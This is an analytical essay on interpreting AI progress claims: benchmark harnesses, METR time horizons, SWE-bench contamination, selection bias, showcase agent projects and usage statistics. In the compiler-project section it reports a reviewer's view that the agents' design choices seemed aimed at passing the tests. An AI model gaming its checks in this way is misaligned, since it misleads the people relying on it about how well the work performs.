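ARC Prize uses two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models. With it, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses the company's own features. For GPT-6 Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. With both harnesses, the model has to work out the rules by itself.

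*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% on the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an even larger gap between the two scores. ARC Prize's *Results*, a dated list of scores, doesn't include the harness used, but its figures for the OpenAI and Google models match their adapter scores, so its figure for Claude Fable 5.2 is probably an adapter score too.

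| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The choice of harness changes both which model is ahead and how fast progress appears to be. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 7.6 percentage points on the standard harness but by only 0.1 with the adapter, where it was already close to 100%. Anyone who compared September's 62.7% with November's 100% would see a rise of 37 points, most of it due to the change of harness.

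A similar mistake was easy to make in September when comparing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6, from July, at 7.8%. That score probably comes from the standard harness, because ARC Prize only committed to publishing both kinds of result when it tested GPT-6 Astra. If so, the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, not its 99.9%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* was right to point out the gap, but its headline overstates the case. A rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in under two months is very large, and the harness can't explain it if both scores come from the same harness.

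The standard harness is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the adapter is closer to what a customer gets from the company's own product. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, which is closer to using the adapter. For measuring how fast agents are improving, using the same approach for both models matters most.

Reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts, needs the same care. On the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on this setting. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort level.

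### Versions, attempts, cost and omissions

Tests change too, often while keeping nearly the same name. In METR's January 2026 figures, GPT-5 had a horizon of 138 minutes on the original task suite and 214 minutes on the newer one, Time Horizon 1.1. Claude Opus 4.5, released about three and a half months after GPT-5, had a horizon of 289 minutes on the old suite and 320 on the new one. Comparing GPT-5's old figure with Opus 4.5's new one gives a doubling time of about three months, while using the new suite for both gives more than six months.

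The number of attempts is easy to overlook. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, noted that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of working out what compiled programs do. This means that at least one of four attempts succeeded on 99.2% of the tasks. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, then

1 − (1 − *p*)⁴ = 0.992

and *p* is about 70%. If some tasks are easier than others, the average success rate on a single attempt would be higher, up to 99.2%. A rival's single-attempt score of 80% could therefore be better or worse.

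Cost and score should be read together, since a higher effort setting can score better and cost less. On ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. Dividing the total cost by the number of tasks makes it easier to compare costs across tests. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

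A budget limit can also remove strong results from a chart. According to its notes, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Applied strictly, that rule would exclude every GPT-6 Astra result, since the cheapest cost $17,332. The notes also say that unfinished tasks count as wrong, so a low score may partly reflect an incomplete run.

Falling prices are a kind of progress that top scores don't show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, observed that in most of OpenAI's launch graphs for GPT-6.2, Anthropic's best models had similar top scores to OpenAI's, but OpenAI's models reached any given score at a much lower price. He also warned that the graphs were somewhat selected and that some showed only OpenAI's models.

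The same questions apply to claims about speed. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra would complete tasks on Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did. But OpenAI had updated its Codex scaffold at the same time, so the figure combines improvements from the model and the scaffold. It also measures how fast the agent works, not its time horizon.

The easiest way to find omissions is to check whether each test in a company's previous announcement appears in the new one. In an October 2026 article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, EconoTimes pointed out that OpenAI had reported no result for the model on GDPval. Professionals write GDPval's tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, an approach OpenAI had called "increasingly necessary" in February. A missing score may mean that the model did badly or that the company moved to another test, so it isn't evidence for or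 against progress.

Rivals' results can also be missing. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Claude Fable 5 had no published score on ARC-AGI-3, so nobody could tell from that test how far ahead OpenAI was. Willison wrote that Astra appeared to be ahead of Fable on most of the benchmarks that OpenAI had run and reported itself.

### What became of SWE-bench Verified

For about a year and a half, coding announcements commonly led with SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 open-source software problems that METR later used in its study of maintainers. OpenAI created it in August 2024 from a larger benchmark, after engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. The model receives a description of the problem and the existing code, but not the tests its change must pass.

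In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly.

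The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing a correct solution. In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A programmer who solved the problem but chose another name would fail. In another, the tests covered three bugs, only one of which was in the description.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so it was only about three points below that level.

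That rise may not have been real progress either. OpenAI found signs of contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the whole six-month gain. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software.

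To see whether other companies' models had the same problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 question Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a version of GPT-5.2 about the benchmark. All three reproduced parts of original solutions or problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so from little more than a problem's identification number.

By early 2026 the benchmark was a poor guide to the speed of progress, because contamination raises scores and unfair tests hold them down. Lee gives METR's time horizons as about 3 hours for GPT-5, from August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, even though the benchmark's gain of six points in six months looks like a slowdown.

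MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, reached its limit in a similar way. Scores stopped rising between 88% and 93%, and about 6.5% of its questions contain errors. When scores on a familiar test stop improving, it's worth finding out how many of the remaining problems are solvable.

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Pro scores can't be added to a series of SWE-bench Verified scores. If a company reports 81% on Verified for one model and 60% on Pro for the next, the second model may still be much better.

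### Two launches, 75 days apart

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 came out about 75 days apart. After METR's March correction, Cotra gave their 50% horizons as about 5 hours and about 12 hours. The doubling time between two models is

doubling time = days between releases / log₂(*h*₂ / *h*₁)

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the earlier and later horizons. Here 12/5 is 2.4, or 1.26 doublings, so the doubling time is 75/1.26, or about 59 days. Combining corrected and uncorrected figures would distort this. With February's uncorrected 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and the corrected 5 hours for Opus 4.5, the answer would be 49 days.

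The uncertainty is much larger than that difference. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved so many of the longest tasks:

| Horizon of Opus 4.6 | Growth from 5 hours | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 1.06 times | Over two years |
| 12 hours | 2.4 times | 59 days |
| 66 hours | 13 times | 20 days |

The two launches are therefore consistent with anything from almost no growth to a doubling every three weeks. Kinniment and colleagues' doubling time of 3.6 months is well within that range. At that pace, a 5-hour horizon would grow to 8 hours in 75 days.

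METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the February estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. If the estimate for Opus 4.5 had stayed at its uncorrected 5 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time would have been about four months with the 8-hour estimate and less than six weeks with the 20-hour one.

The comparison is somewhat more reliable than the table implies, because METR tested both models on the same tasks. If those tasks are unusually easy for AI, both horizons are too long, but their ratio can still be about right. Errors in the human completion times also partly cancel, which is why ErnestScribbler found doubling times more stable than horizons.

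How much cancels depends on the correlation between the two errors. If each horizon is uncertain by σ₁ and σ₂ doublings, and the correlation is ρ, the uncertainty in the growth between them is

√(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If each model's horizon estimate has an error of one doubling, the growth between them is uncertain by 1.4 doublings if the errors are unrelated and by 0.6 if their correlation is 0.8. METR publishes its data and code, so an analyst can estimate this uncertainty properly by drawing the same sample of tasks for both models in every bootstrap round and recording the ratio of their horizons.

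The cancellation is only partial, because chance affects each model's runs separately and the few very long tasks that only the newer model can solve affect the two estimates differently. Those tasks largely determine how high the estimate for Opus 4.6 goes.

Relying on one pair of launches is risky. If the horizon had kept doubling every two months from 12 hours in early February, it would have reached about 350 hours by 20 November. Kinniment and colleagues' best result for a public model was 27 hours. For the extrapolation to be right, their harder tasks would have to account for the thirteenfold difference.

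### Why record scores look too good

News coverage concentrates on the latest model to set a record. On 25 February 2026, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* said METR's latest results had moved the mood "from feverish to panicked". Six days later, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated the record.

Record-setting estimates tend to be too high, even when nobody makes a mistake. A model can rank first because it is better, because its estimate happened to be too high, or both. Suppose several models have the same true horizon, and each estimate has an independent, bell-shaped error with a standard deviation of one doubling. About two thirds of the estimates would be within a factor of 2 of the truth. The highest of three estimates would be 0.85 doublings too high on average, and the highest of ten would be 1.54 doublings too high.

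| Equal models tested | How far the best one overstates the true horizon | If half of the error variance is shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No average bias | No average bias |
| 3 | 1.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 | 2.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 2.9 times | 2.1 times |

The last column is more realistic for models tested on the same suite. An error that affects all of them equally doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't add to the selection effect, but it can still make every horizon too long or too short.

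The bias grows when more models are close to the record or when measurements become noisier, and this growth makes the trend line steeper. A constant bias would raise the whole line without changing its slope. Suppose the true doubling time is 3.6 months, and over a year the number of equal models at the frontier rises from three to ten. In the independent case, the increase in bias adds 0.7 doublings to the 3.3 that really occurred, so the doubling time appears to be 3 months.

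Selecting only record-holders can also hide progress. If the best of three equal models appears 1.8 times better than it is, a new model that is truly 1.5 times better than those three will usually fail to beat the record, and coverage of record-holders alone would describe a stall. Looking at all the leading models from a given period, including runners-up, reduces this problem, although METR's trend line uses only record-setters.

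The same bias affects a single announcement if a company tries many tests, scaffolds and settings and publishes only the best results. Readers who can't see the other results can't calculate how much to subtract from the published scores. For this reason, results deserve more weight if an outside organisation obtained them under rules it set in advance.

### What release dates hide

Launches come in clusters. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 and 2 September, and Claude Fable 5.2, two versions of Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 between 9 and 17 November. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier visual-puzzle test, the best score in the list stayed at 92.5% from 9 July until GPT-6 reached 95.0% on 2 September. In late August, a reader might have thought progress had stopped, and comparing late August with early September would have made eight weeks of progress look like a few days' worth.

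Measurement adds a further delay, often of several weeks. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, but METR didn't add it to its results until 4 February 2026. When Cotra made her forecasts on 14 January, the longest measured horizon was still Opus 4.5's 5 hours. GPT-5.2 was already available, and METR later put its horizon at about 6 hours. METR then added Opus 4.6 on 20 February, so the record seemed to double in 16 days, even though the two models were released about two months apart. Growth rates should therefore be calculated from release dates, not the dates when results appear.

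Some models never get a score. METR's results have gaps, and ARC Prize has no ARC-AGI-3 result for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. A gap can make progress look later than it was, and it can make the next measured model look like a sudden jump from a much older one.

Companies also have stronger models than the ones they sell. When Marcus criticised exaggerated reactions to Astra in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, OpenAI was still testing the model internally, and METR used evidence about unreleased models in its assessment of Anthropic. Public scores therefore lag somewhat behind the best models.

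The delay between finishing a model and releasing it distorts the doubling time calculated from release dates only if the delay changes. Suppose a company finishes two models six months apart, and the second has four times the horizon of the first, so the true doubling time is three months. If the company releases the first after one month and the second after four, the launches are nine months apart and the doubling time appears to be four and a half months. If it instead releases the first after four months and the second after one, the launches are three months apart and the doubling time appears to be about six and a half weeks.

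## Weighing reports from the makers of coding tools

Companies that sell coding agents also publish reports of the agents at work. A report may describe one ambitious project, give the share of code that AI writes, quote an engineer's impression of a new model, or present statistics about the company's own staff. Such reports can show that agents can now do something new, but they rarely show how often agents succeed, which is what a time horizon measures.

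### Three showcase projects

In early 2026 Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into processor instructions. He reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that the work took two weeks and cost just under $20,000 in computing. The 100,000-line compiler could compile Linux for three families of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites.

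Carlini also listed the compiler's faults. On ordinary PC processors, one stage of starting Linux needs code that fits into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced over 60 kilobytes, so it relies on GCC, an established compiler, for that stage. Even at its best, the agents' compiler produced less efficient programs than GCC with optimisations switched off.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, then reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). He called it real progress and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests, and the project's list of bugs suggested that the compiler did worse on other code. The 99% figure therefore probably overstates how well it would handle new programs.

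On 14 January 2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, 2026) described how hundreds of agents at Cursor, a code-editor company, wrote over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. It didn't state how well the browser worked. Two days later, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the code didn't compile, and that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly either.

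Cursor soon added instructions for building the browser, and Willison had it running on 19 January (*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026). Google's home page was legible and mostly correct, though a huge plus sign floated near the search button. It was therefore wrong to conclude that the agents had produced nothing, but also too trusting to take the announcement to mean a usable browser.

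Lin later explained the broken versions in an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026). He said Cursor let agents introduce small errors because making sure every change compiled would have slowed down the roughly 2,000 agents working at the peak. The agents had also used an existing library for some of the page layout and switched JavaScript off, so "from scratch" was an overstatement.

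Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in September 2026, was easier to judge. Mathematicians have had a proof since 1995, and the agents had to rewrite it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reported that dozens of agents did this in 11 days, writing 13 million lines.

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has £1 million in funding over five years to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool on it, and it passed. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wrote that the work adds essentially nothing to mathematics but demonstrates what AI can now formalize. The agents did build on earlier human work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* counts 106 files adapted from two existing projects. The agents' main argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, and an earlier formalization covers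 the smaller ones.

### What a showcase proves and what it omits

A successful showcase shows that agents can do a particular thing at some cost. This is consistent with a much shorter time horizon. Writing a C compiler would take one person far longer than 12 hours, the time horizon METR estimated for Opus 4.6, but a time horizon describes typical success across many tasks. We can't estimate that success rate from one chosen project that used many agents and purpose-built tests.

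Failed attempts are the most damaging thing for a company to leave out. If it tries ten projects and publishes only the one that works, readers see a perfect record when the success rate was 10%. Anthropic disclosed that its first attempts at Fermat failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating. The agents succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, so some of the improvement came from a better scaffold.

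People may also contribute to work described as "largely autonomous". Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but spent most of the effort on tests and feedback. When all 16 agents got stuck on the same bug in compiling Linux, Carlini built a test that compiled most files with GCC and only a few with the agents' compiler, so that each agent could work on a different bug. The Fermat agents needed less help. A small team started the run, and one researcher, Tianyi Peng, sent occasional instructions about priorities.

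The published costs are incomplete. Carlini's $20,000 excludes Carlini's own time. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* estimated $300,000 for Fermat by multiplying the six billion tokens the agents wrote by the list price of a comparable model. Anthropic's cost would be lower than the list price, but the estimate leaves out the tokens the agents read. In the compiler project, agents read 14 tokens for every one they wrote, though companies usually charge less for tokens read. Cursor gave no cost for its trillions of tokens. At an average of $1 per million, each trillion would cost $1 million.

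A large bill for an agent project doesn't show that the result required that much spending. Annoyed by the publicity for Cursor's browser, a developer called embedding-shapes built another one in three days with a single agent. Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, found it really impressive. It had 20,000 lines of code, while Cursor's had about 1.6 million. Nobody has compared the two browsers on the same set of pages, so it isn't clear what Cursor's extra code achieved.

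All three projects also suited agents unusually well. Lin picked a browser because its behaviour is well specified and anyone can see whether a page looks right. Carlini had ready-made test suites and a working compiler to compare against, and the Fermat agents had a published proof and an automatic checker. Most jobs have nothing comparable, so showcases probably overstate agents' abilities even more than METR's tasks do.

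A showcase is more useful for measuring progress when somebody repeats it. Carlini had given the compiler project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6, released about 75 days later, could compile Linux. That is good evidence of rapid improvement on this project, though Carlini doesn't say whether the earlier models had the same tests and the same number of agents.

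### How much of the code AI writes

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The first deadline fell in September 2025 and the second in March 2026. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

If the prediction was about all code, it failed. METR (2026) reported in February that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits, or saved sets of changes, on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. This figure leaves out other companies' agents and AI-written code that people committed under their own names. Those would have had to account for another 86% of commits to make the prediction true even five months late.

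Amodei said in October 2025 that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. That claim is much narrower than the prediction, since it covers only firms that adopted agents early.

Even within one company, agents' share of the work depends on what is counted. In the follow-up *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin wrote that agents had made the vast majority of the browser's commits. The newsletter Coding Beauty put agents' share of the pull requests (proposed changes that somebody reviews before they join the main code) that Cursor merged internally at 30%. That figure covers only agents that run on remote servers, so it leaves out code that Cursor's engineers wrote with AI on their own machines.

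| What is counted | Evidence | Did AI write 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| All commits on GitHub | Claude Code wrote about 4% in February 2026 | Almost certainly not |
| Code at Anthropic | Amodei's statement in October 2025 | Perhaps, by Anthropic's own count |
| Pull requests merged at Cursor | Remote agents made 30% | Not by remote agents alone |
| Commits to Cursor's browser | Agents made the "vast majority" | Probably |

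Counting lines instead of changes can alter the result just as much. Suppose a team merges ten changes. Agents wrote three, at 3,000 lines each, and people wrote the other seven, which total 1,000 lines. AI then wrote 90% of the lines but 30% of the changes. Counting lines tends to favor agents because they can produce so many. About 2.5 million of the lines in Anthropic's Fermat proof are automatically generated boilerplate, standard text that adds nothing to the argument.

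Agents can also write a high share of the code without replacing an equal share of human work. If people keep writing 100 lines a day and agents add 900 that nobody would otherwise have written, AI writes 90% of the code. The share can then rise because the agents are cheap, even if the length of task they can finish doesn't change.

### Engineers' impressions

Launch material often includes praise from customers who tried the model early. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, Silas Alberti of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, placed Claude Fable 5 among the true step changes that come roughly once a year. *Working at the frontier* also includes an interview with Yusuke Kaji of the Japanese company Rakuten that presents the model as a step change for long-running agents.

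Both men have used several generations of these models on real work, so their opinions are informative. But Anthropic chose whom to interview, and Cognition sells a product that depends on Claude.

The best evidence on how far to trust such impressions comes from a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR paid experienced open-source developers $150 an hour to work on tasks from projects they contributed to. The developers described each task before METR decided at random whether they could use AI on it, and then recorded how long the task took.

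Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the cut had been 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The result surprised both the researchers and the developers, according to Fortune.

On a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, these averages mean that the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it, actually needed 119, and afterwards thought they had needed 80. That later estimate was about a third too low. If other developers misjudge by the same factor, AI has saved time only for those who report saving more than about a third of their time.

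The size of the error could easily differ for other people and newer tools. The developers already knew their projects well, which left less for an agent to contribute, and the models dated from early 2025. The slowdown measures how useful agents were to particular people at one time, not whether agents were improving. A model can complete longer tasks than its predecessor and still take up more of an expert's time than it saves.

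### The follow-up that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It eventually included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers and 4% less for the 47 new ones.

Neither result excludes a slowdown. The interval for the returning developers runs from 38% less time to 9% more, and for the new ones from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks the true benefit was larger than these figures imply, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

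For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on six of them and an hour and a half on each of the other four, for a total saving of 6 hours out of 20, or 30%. If the developer withholds three of those four, the trial includes only seven tasks, and the measured saving is 1.5 hours out of 14, or 11%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some participants often left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they struggled to tell how much time a task had taken.

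METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but called its data very weak evidence for the size of the change. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a short summary for general readers, is less cautious and says the data suggest "material acceleration". METR's longer account is the better guide because it includes the intervals. O'Reilly suggested that the trouble with the follow-up study was arguably more revealing than the original result. That trouble does show that many developers had come to value AI highly, but developers in the first trial also valued it while it was slowing them down.

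### A company's internal statistics

Internal statistics avoid one weakness of showcases and testimonials, because a company can count everything its staff do instead of picking the best examples. OpenAI's report of September 2026 is among the most detailed. It describes agent use throughout the company's research organization, including how often agents succeeded on delegated work.

The most quoted figure is OpenAI's calculation that its researchers used 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time. One agent running around the clock uses three a day, so the ratio would be almost the same if each researcher kept a single agent running continuously. OpenAI didn't measure how much the agents accomplished, although press accounts said they did three days' work for every human one. If a new model finished the same jobs in half the time,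 the ratio would fall.

Some of the more modest evidence in the report is harder to dismiss. Fewer researchers were asking for help in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the traffic. One team had stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. Researchers were presumably getting answers from agents instead of colleagues.

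OpenAI acknowledged that other figures have competing explanations. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Outsiders can't recalculate these figures, and OpenAI called its measurement efforts preliminary.

### What anecdotes are good for

Anecdotes often appear before measurements. Lattner published his review of the compiler on 18 February 2026, two days before METR added Opus 4.6 to its results. By then, it was already public that the model had compiled Linux where its predecessor had failed. METR's first estimate also indicated an improvement, with a horizon more than twice that of Opus 4.5.

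Reports from toolmakers also cover work that no test includes. No benchmark would have recorded the empty office hours at OpenAI. When METR's later trial became unreliable, its researchers relied partly on conversations with participants to judge that AI was helping more than before, even though their first trial had shown how wrong participants can be about this.

A report deserves more attention if the writer tried the same job on earlier models, described what went wrong, and released something that other people could run. Carlini did all three. An earlier prediction also helps. In January 2026, Willison predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and within weeks found that Cursor's browser was about as good as the one Willison had imagined.

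### How far one report should move an estimate

A report is informative only if it is more likely when the model is a big advance than when it isn't. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the report if the model is a step change) / (chance of the report if it isn't)

Suppose that one launch in five is a step change, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Suppose also that the company's material includes enthusiastic customer reports for 95% of these launches and 80% of ordinary ones. Seeing such a report changes the odds to 0.25 × 0.95/0.80, or about 0.30, which raises the probability of a step change from 20% to 23%.

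| What a reader sees | Chance at a step change | Chance at an ordinary launch | Probability of a step change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enthusiastic customer in the launch material | 95% | 80% | 23% |
| No enthusiastic customer | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Enthusiasm from an independent reviewer who is seldom impressed | 60% | 10% | 60% |

With these numbers, missing praise is stronger evidence than praise, since it lowers the estimate from 20% to 6%. The independent reviewer's enthusiasm is much stronger evidence than the customer's because it is rare at ordinary launches. The percentages are illustrative, but a reader can estimate real ones by counting how many of a company's last ten launches came with talk of a step change.

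Several testimonials from one launch shouldn't count as separate evidence. If ten customers' opinions were independent, multiplying the odds by 0.95/0.80 ten times would raise the probability to 58%. But a company that wants ten enthusiastic customers can usually find them whether or not the model is a step change, so the nine testimonials after the first add almost no evidence.

The same calculation gives the expected change in time horizon. Suppose a step change adds two doublings to the previous horizon and an ordinary launch adds half a doubling. Before any reports, the expected gain is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8 doublings. The customer's praise raises it to 0.84, an increase equal to about five days of progress if horizons double every 3.6 months. The reviewer's praise raises it to 1.4, an increase equal to a little over two months.

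## Measuring how much the tools are used and what software results

A better model adds to the supply of software only after people get access to it, use it regularly and give it real work. Someone then has to accept the code, release it and find users for it. Each of these steps has its own statistics.

| Step | Usual measure | Where it comes from | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | People with an account or licence | Employers and vendors | Includes people who never use the tool |
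| Regular use | Active users, or hours of use a day | Vendors' logs and surveys | Vendors define "active", and survey respondents select themselves |
| Work handed over | Length of tasks, agents' running time, spending | Vendors' logs | Includes failed attempts |
| Code produced | Commits or lines written by AI | Labels, or programs that detect AI-written code | Labels are often missing, and detectors make mistakes |
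| Code accepted | Merged pull requests, and the share that developers later revert (undo) | Companies' records and GitHub | Improves if reviewers become less strict |
| Software released | New versions and new apps | GitHub and app stores | Leaves out software that firms build for themselves |
| Software used | Downloads and ratings | App stores | New software takes time to find users |

### Access and regular use

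Nearly every programmer who answers surveys now uses AI. Google's 2025 DORA report on software development put adoption at 90%, according to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) reports that 44% used AI tools at all in 2023 and 62% in 2024. Because these earlier figures include people who used AI for less than an hour a day, comparing them with the 80% understates the growth, if the samples are comparable.

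Respondents to Stack Overflow's survey may not be typical of programmers. The 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries, but only 14,304 people answered its question about trusting AI. Just 74 of them said they were unsure or didn't use AI tools, so programmers who avoid AI may have skipped the question. Stack Overflow also gets far fewer questions than it used to. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, counted 986 new ones in September 2026, compared with a peak of 207,000 a month in 2014. Freelancers and the self-employed rose from 3.9% of respondents to 10.5% in a year. Stack Overflow thinks more people are choosing to work for themselves, but the survey may have reached different people.

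The wording of the answer options matters too. The same survey reports that 87% of respondents have some trust in AI's output, up from 31% in 2025, but more than half of that 87% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which many people would call a lack of trust.

Self-reported benefits, by contrast, have fallen. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers a survey by Atlassian, which makes software for development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. The tools are unlikely to have become that much worse. Someone who has used AI every day for a year may no longer remember how long the work took without it, and METR's trial showed that developers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. Developers may also have spent some of the saved time correcting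 AI's mistakes.

Vendors have more precise usage data but also more reason to present it favorably. Johnston and colleagues report that Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of individual users who aren't developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. A multiple that large depends heavily on how few of these users there were at the start.

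Within OpenAI, about 98% of employees use Codex, up from roughly 40% in August 2025. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots* stresses that every number comes from the company selling the product. The bigger problem is that OpenAI is unusual, because its staff have easy access to its best agents. Johnston and colleagues found that adoption elsewhere was lower and more uneven.

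### How much work people hand over

According to OpenAI, 70.2% of individual Codex users in May 2026 made at least one request that would take a person more than an hour, and 25.6% made at least one that would take a person more than eight hours. An AI model estimated these times using a random sample of 0.1% of users. The figures count requests whether or not the agent succeeded.

They also rise when people simply make more requests. If each request has a probability *q* of being that long, and a user makes *n* independent requests, then

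share of users with at least one = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose 1% of requests are longer than eight hours. Then 3% of people who make three requests each will make at least one that long, compared with 26% of people who make thirty. The nearly tenfold rise that Johnston and colleagues reported could therefore come from people using Codex ten times as often for the same mix of work. More ambitious requests probably contributed, but this measure can't show how much.

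How long agents work without supervision is harder to establish. By June, OpenAI's internal users at the 99th percentile of usage regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which takes at least three agents working in parallel. That total doesn't show how long any one agent ran before a person checked on it.

Another common measure, the share of tokens, depends on how it is averaged. Codex produces 99.8% of all the tokens that OpenAI's products generate for its staff, but for the average employee the share is a little over 85%. The first figure is higher because heavy users dominate the total. Among enterprise customers, Codex produced 64% of combined Codex and ChatGPT output in June, though OpenAI notes that agents' tasks typically generate more text than conversations.

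### Spending and code at OpenAI

OpenAI values its researchers' agent use at the prices outside customers would pay. Its chart shows the median researcher using about $50 a day in April 2026, $150 in June and $600 in late August. At the 90th percentile, use exceeded $7,000 a day. The median grew twelvefold in about four and a half months, doubling every five or six weeks. Emberson found a similar pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, written for Epoch AI.

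Time horizons that double every 3.6 months would have grown only about 2.4-fold over the same period. Most of the increase in spending must therefore have come from running more agents, using more expensive models, or both. Before June, the research organisation's agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI, they ran for 3.1 hours for every hour its people worked.

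Spending measures how much computing people use, and prices can distort even that. If OpenAI halved its price per token, the same work would appear as half the spending. A researcher who runs ten agents on a problem and discards nine of the results also spends ten times as much as one who gets the right result from a single run.

OpenAI also tracks how much code its research teams write, but warns that although code is simple to count, it isn't clear how closely the amount reflects progress in research. The same problem applies to Anthropic's report that its Mythos model increased merged lines of code eightfold.

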